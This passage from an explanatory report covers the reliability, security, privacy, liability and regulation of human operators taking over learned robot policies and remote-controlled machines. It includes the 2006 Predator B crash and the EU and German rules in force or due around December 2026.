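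The last row uses assumed numbers to illustrate Bainbridge's warning about rare failures and fading skills. If d and h fall to 0.70 as the policy improves, a policy that fails a tenth as often makes the whole system only about twice as safe.

The model leaves out harm from needless takeovers, and it counts a broken mug the same as a broken arm. A designer can deal with the second problem by calculating each kind of harm separately. A robot may need 0.95 for dropped parts and 0.9999 for crushed fingers, and only an automatic stop can provide the higher figure.

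### When one cause disables everything

The formula multiplies d by h, which assumes that the monitor, the link and the operator fail independently. But a power failure can stop the robot, its radio and the operator's screen together. Smoke that makes the policy fail by obscuring its camera can also obscure the camera that the operator relies on.

Let c be the share of failures whose cause also disables the fallback. The rate becomes

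λ[c + (1 − c)(1 − dh)]

Setting c to 5% cuts the time between unrecovered failures from 1,030 hours to about 700 at the starting point, and from 5,030 hours to about 1,450 in the system with d and h at 0.99. Shared causes therefore matter most where the individual parts are already good, and a better monitor or more training will not remove them. A battery for the brakes, a second link over a different network and a camera that the policy does not use can each lower c.

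### What remote control adds

The communication link to the operator can fail, and an outsider could use it to gain access to the robot. Designers choose how the robot behaves when the link drops, but the robot must first detect the loss. The European Union requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically when no validation signal arrives within a set time, and to respond only to their intended control units.

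An intruder who takes over the operator's station can do everything the operator can, and the robot's own controllers will carry out smooth, well-formed commands no matter who sends them. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr requires encrypted links, certificates that let vehicle and station identify each other, and a personal key for each remote driver. Unauthorised access to the link must send the vehicle into its safe state. This protects against hijacking but makes it easier to stop cars on purpose, because someone with a radio jammer can trigger the same response. The safe state therefore has to be safe even when an attacker chooses the moment to trigger it.

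Home robots also raise a privacy problem. An operator who does chores through a robot such as NEO can see the residents, their post and their medicines. Software could blur faces and screens before the pictures leave the house, or keep the robot out of a bedroom. But heavy blurring can make a takeover less safe, because the operator needs to see hazards such as a child's hand next to the gripper. Recordings of takeovers are also useful training data, so the company has a reason to keep them after the chore is done. Residents can reasonably ask who is watching, when, and how long the company keeps the recordings.

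### A crash after a change of consoles

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft of US Customs and Border Protection, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while a pilot on the ground was in control. One of the control station's two consoles had locked up, and the pilot had switched control to the other.

According to a summary of the investigation in Aviation Accident Summaries, the pilot changed consoles without using the checklist, which said to match the second console's levers to those on the first before switching. One lever, normally in the middle position on the second console, had to be moved forward to keep the engine running. It was in the fuel cutoff position, so switching consoles shut off the engine's fuel. The aircraft came down in a remote area at about 3:50 a.m., and no one on the ground was hurt, according to AeroSafety World (2007).

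The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named the missed checklist and the absence of a flight instructor as the probable cause. The pilot was allowed to fly only with an instructor present. The agency also listed repeated, unresolved console lockups and the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures.

The lever had the same effect on the aircraft as a misaligned handle has on a robot arm. Software that blocked the switch until the levers matched would have prevented the crash, even if the pilot forgot to match them. One aircraft accident is not evidence of how often such errors happen with robot arms, but it shows how a fault in the operator's own equipment can make a handover necessary and then cause an accident during it.

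### Who is responsible when both acted

The NTSB listed causes involving a pilot, an agency and a manufacturer. Shared control makes assigning responsibility harder, because blending the two commands can produce a movement that nobody chose, as in the collision with the post. To find the cause, an investigator needs a record of both commands, the arbitration weight and the delayed picture that the operator saw.

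Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI brake fails to recognise a colleague. The driver gets no warning that explains the failure, and there is no record of whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The two trade unionists argue that those who design, make and deploy the technology should be responsible. Their argument is persuasive where the worker had no real chance to intervene, but less so where a trained operator skips a known step. Most takeovers will fall somewhere between these two cases.

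European rules differ on who can see recorded data. The European Union requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to allow data on their safety-related decisions to be recorded and stored for one year, but only so that authorities can check whether the machine complies. For remote driving, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr goes further and gives people with legal claims after an accident a right to the vehicle keeper's data. Under its rules, the remote driver is legally the driver while steering or obliged to steer, and the vehicle's insurance must cover that person's liability.

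### The rules in December 2026

ISO 10218:2025 is the main international standard for industrial robots, with one part for the robot and one for the complete installation. It covers emergency and protective stops and the reliability of safety functions, and the 2025 edition added cybersecurity. The fallback it provides for is stopping the robot. It leaves users to decide how to detect a learned policy's mistakes and how quickly a remote operator must respond. The standard is not legally binding by itself, but manufacturers commonly follow standards to show that they meet the law.

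The EU's machinery regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, provides for a remote supervisor who watches autonomous mobile machines and receives alerts. The supervisor may only start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its movement and working area, directly or through a screen. The machine must carry out its own safety functions even when a supervisor gives orders, and it may not run when the supervisory function is off.

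The European Union's machinery regulation also leaves much of telerobotics unclear. Under its supervisory rules, a supervisor may only start or stop the machine or move it to safety, so they may not use its arm to free a jammed valve. An operator who does that appears to fall under the separate rules for remote control, so a single takeover may move from one set of rules to the other. The regulation sets no limit on how many machines a supervisor may watch and no required response time. The supervisory rules do not cover arms bolted to the floor, and the regulation excludes machines for nuclear installations where compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

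Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which does not yet apply, will require providers to design high-risk AI systems for human oversight, so that people can understand the systems' limits, guard against trusting them too much, override them and stop them in a safe state. These requirements come closest to covering the situation awareness an operator needs to take over, but they do not specify how much time or information the operator must have.

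In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these obligations to December 2027 for some high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The same law removed machinery from the AI Act's direct high-risk rules and required the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, a manufacturer should then need one assessment instead of two. Until those requirements apply, a robot maker must meet the machinery rules but has no binding duty under Article 14. Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot fill this gap because they cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

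IEC 80601-2-77 covers robotically assisted surgical equipment. It builds on the general standard for electrical medical equipment, which requires that a single fault, such as a broken sensor or cable, not create an unacceptable risk. The manufacturer's risk analysis largely determines which functions the robot must keep after a fault. IEC 80601-2-77 was developed around robots that a surgeon steers, and it does not specify how closely a surgeon must check a cut that software has planned.

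The German ordinance is the most specific of these rules about the remote person. It has applied since 1 December 2025, and it requires:

- a remote driver who controls one vehicle at a time and is at least 21, with a licence held for three years
- training that includes taking over and giving back control
- a breath test before each shift, and equipment that checks that the driver is present and attentive
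- a top speed of 80 km/h
- emergency stop switches for the passengers and the remote driver

The ordinance also ties speed to delay. It allows a total of 0.2 seconds for the video to reach the driver and the command to return to the car, which travels 4.4 metres in that time at 80 km/h. If the delay grows to 0.25 seconds, the driver must slow to 64 km/h to keep the distance at 4.4 metres. At 0.4 seconds the limit would be 40 km/h. A similar rule would suit robot arms, which also push deeper into a surface when the delay is longer.

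If the link fails, the car must detect the failure itself and reach its safe state without endangering others. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and removed the cause. The ordinance allows simpler automation for this manoeuvre than German law requires of automated driving, and it does not state how often the manoeuvre must succeed. Because it requires one driver per vehicle, it also does not address the hardest staffing question, which is how many self-driving machines one person can back up.

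The German insurers' association GDV, commenting on the ordinance's 2024 draft, described remote driving as one of several bridging technologies on the way to autonomous vehicles, in which a person backs up automation that is not yet good enough. The ordinance expires on 30 November 2030. Before then, vehicle keepers must have independent researchers study its effects on road safety and remote drivers, with a final report due 36 months after each vehicle's registration.
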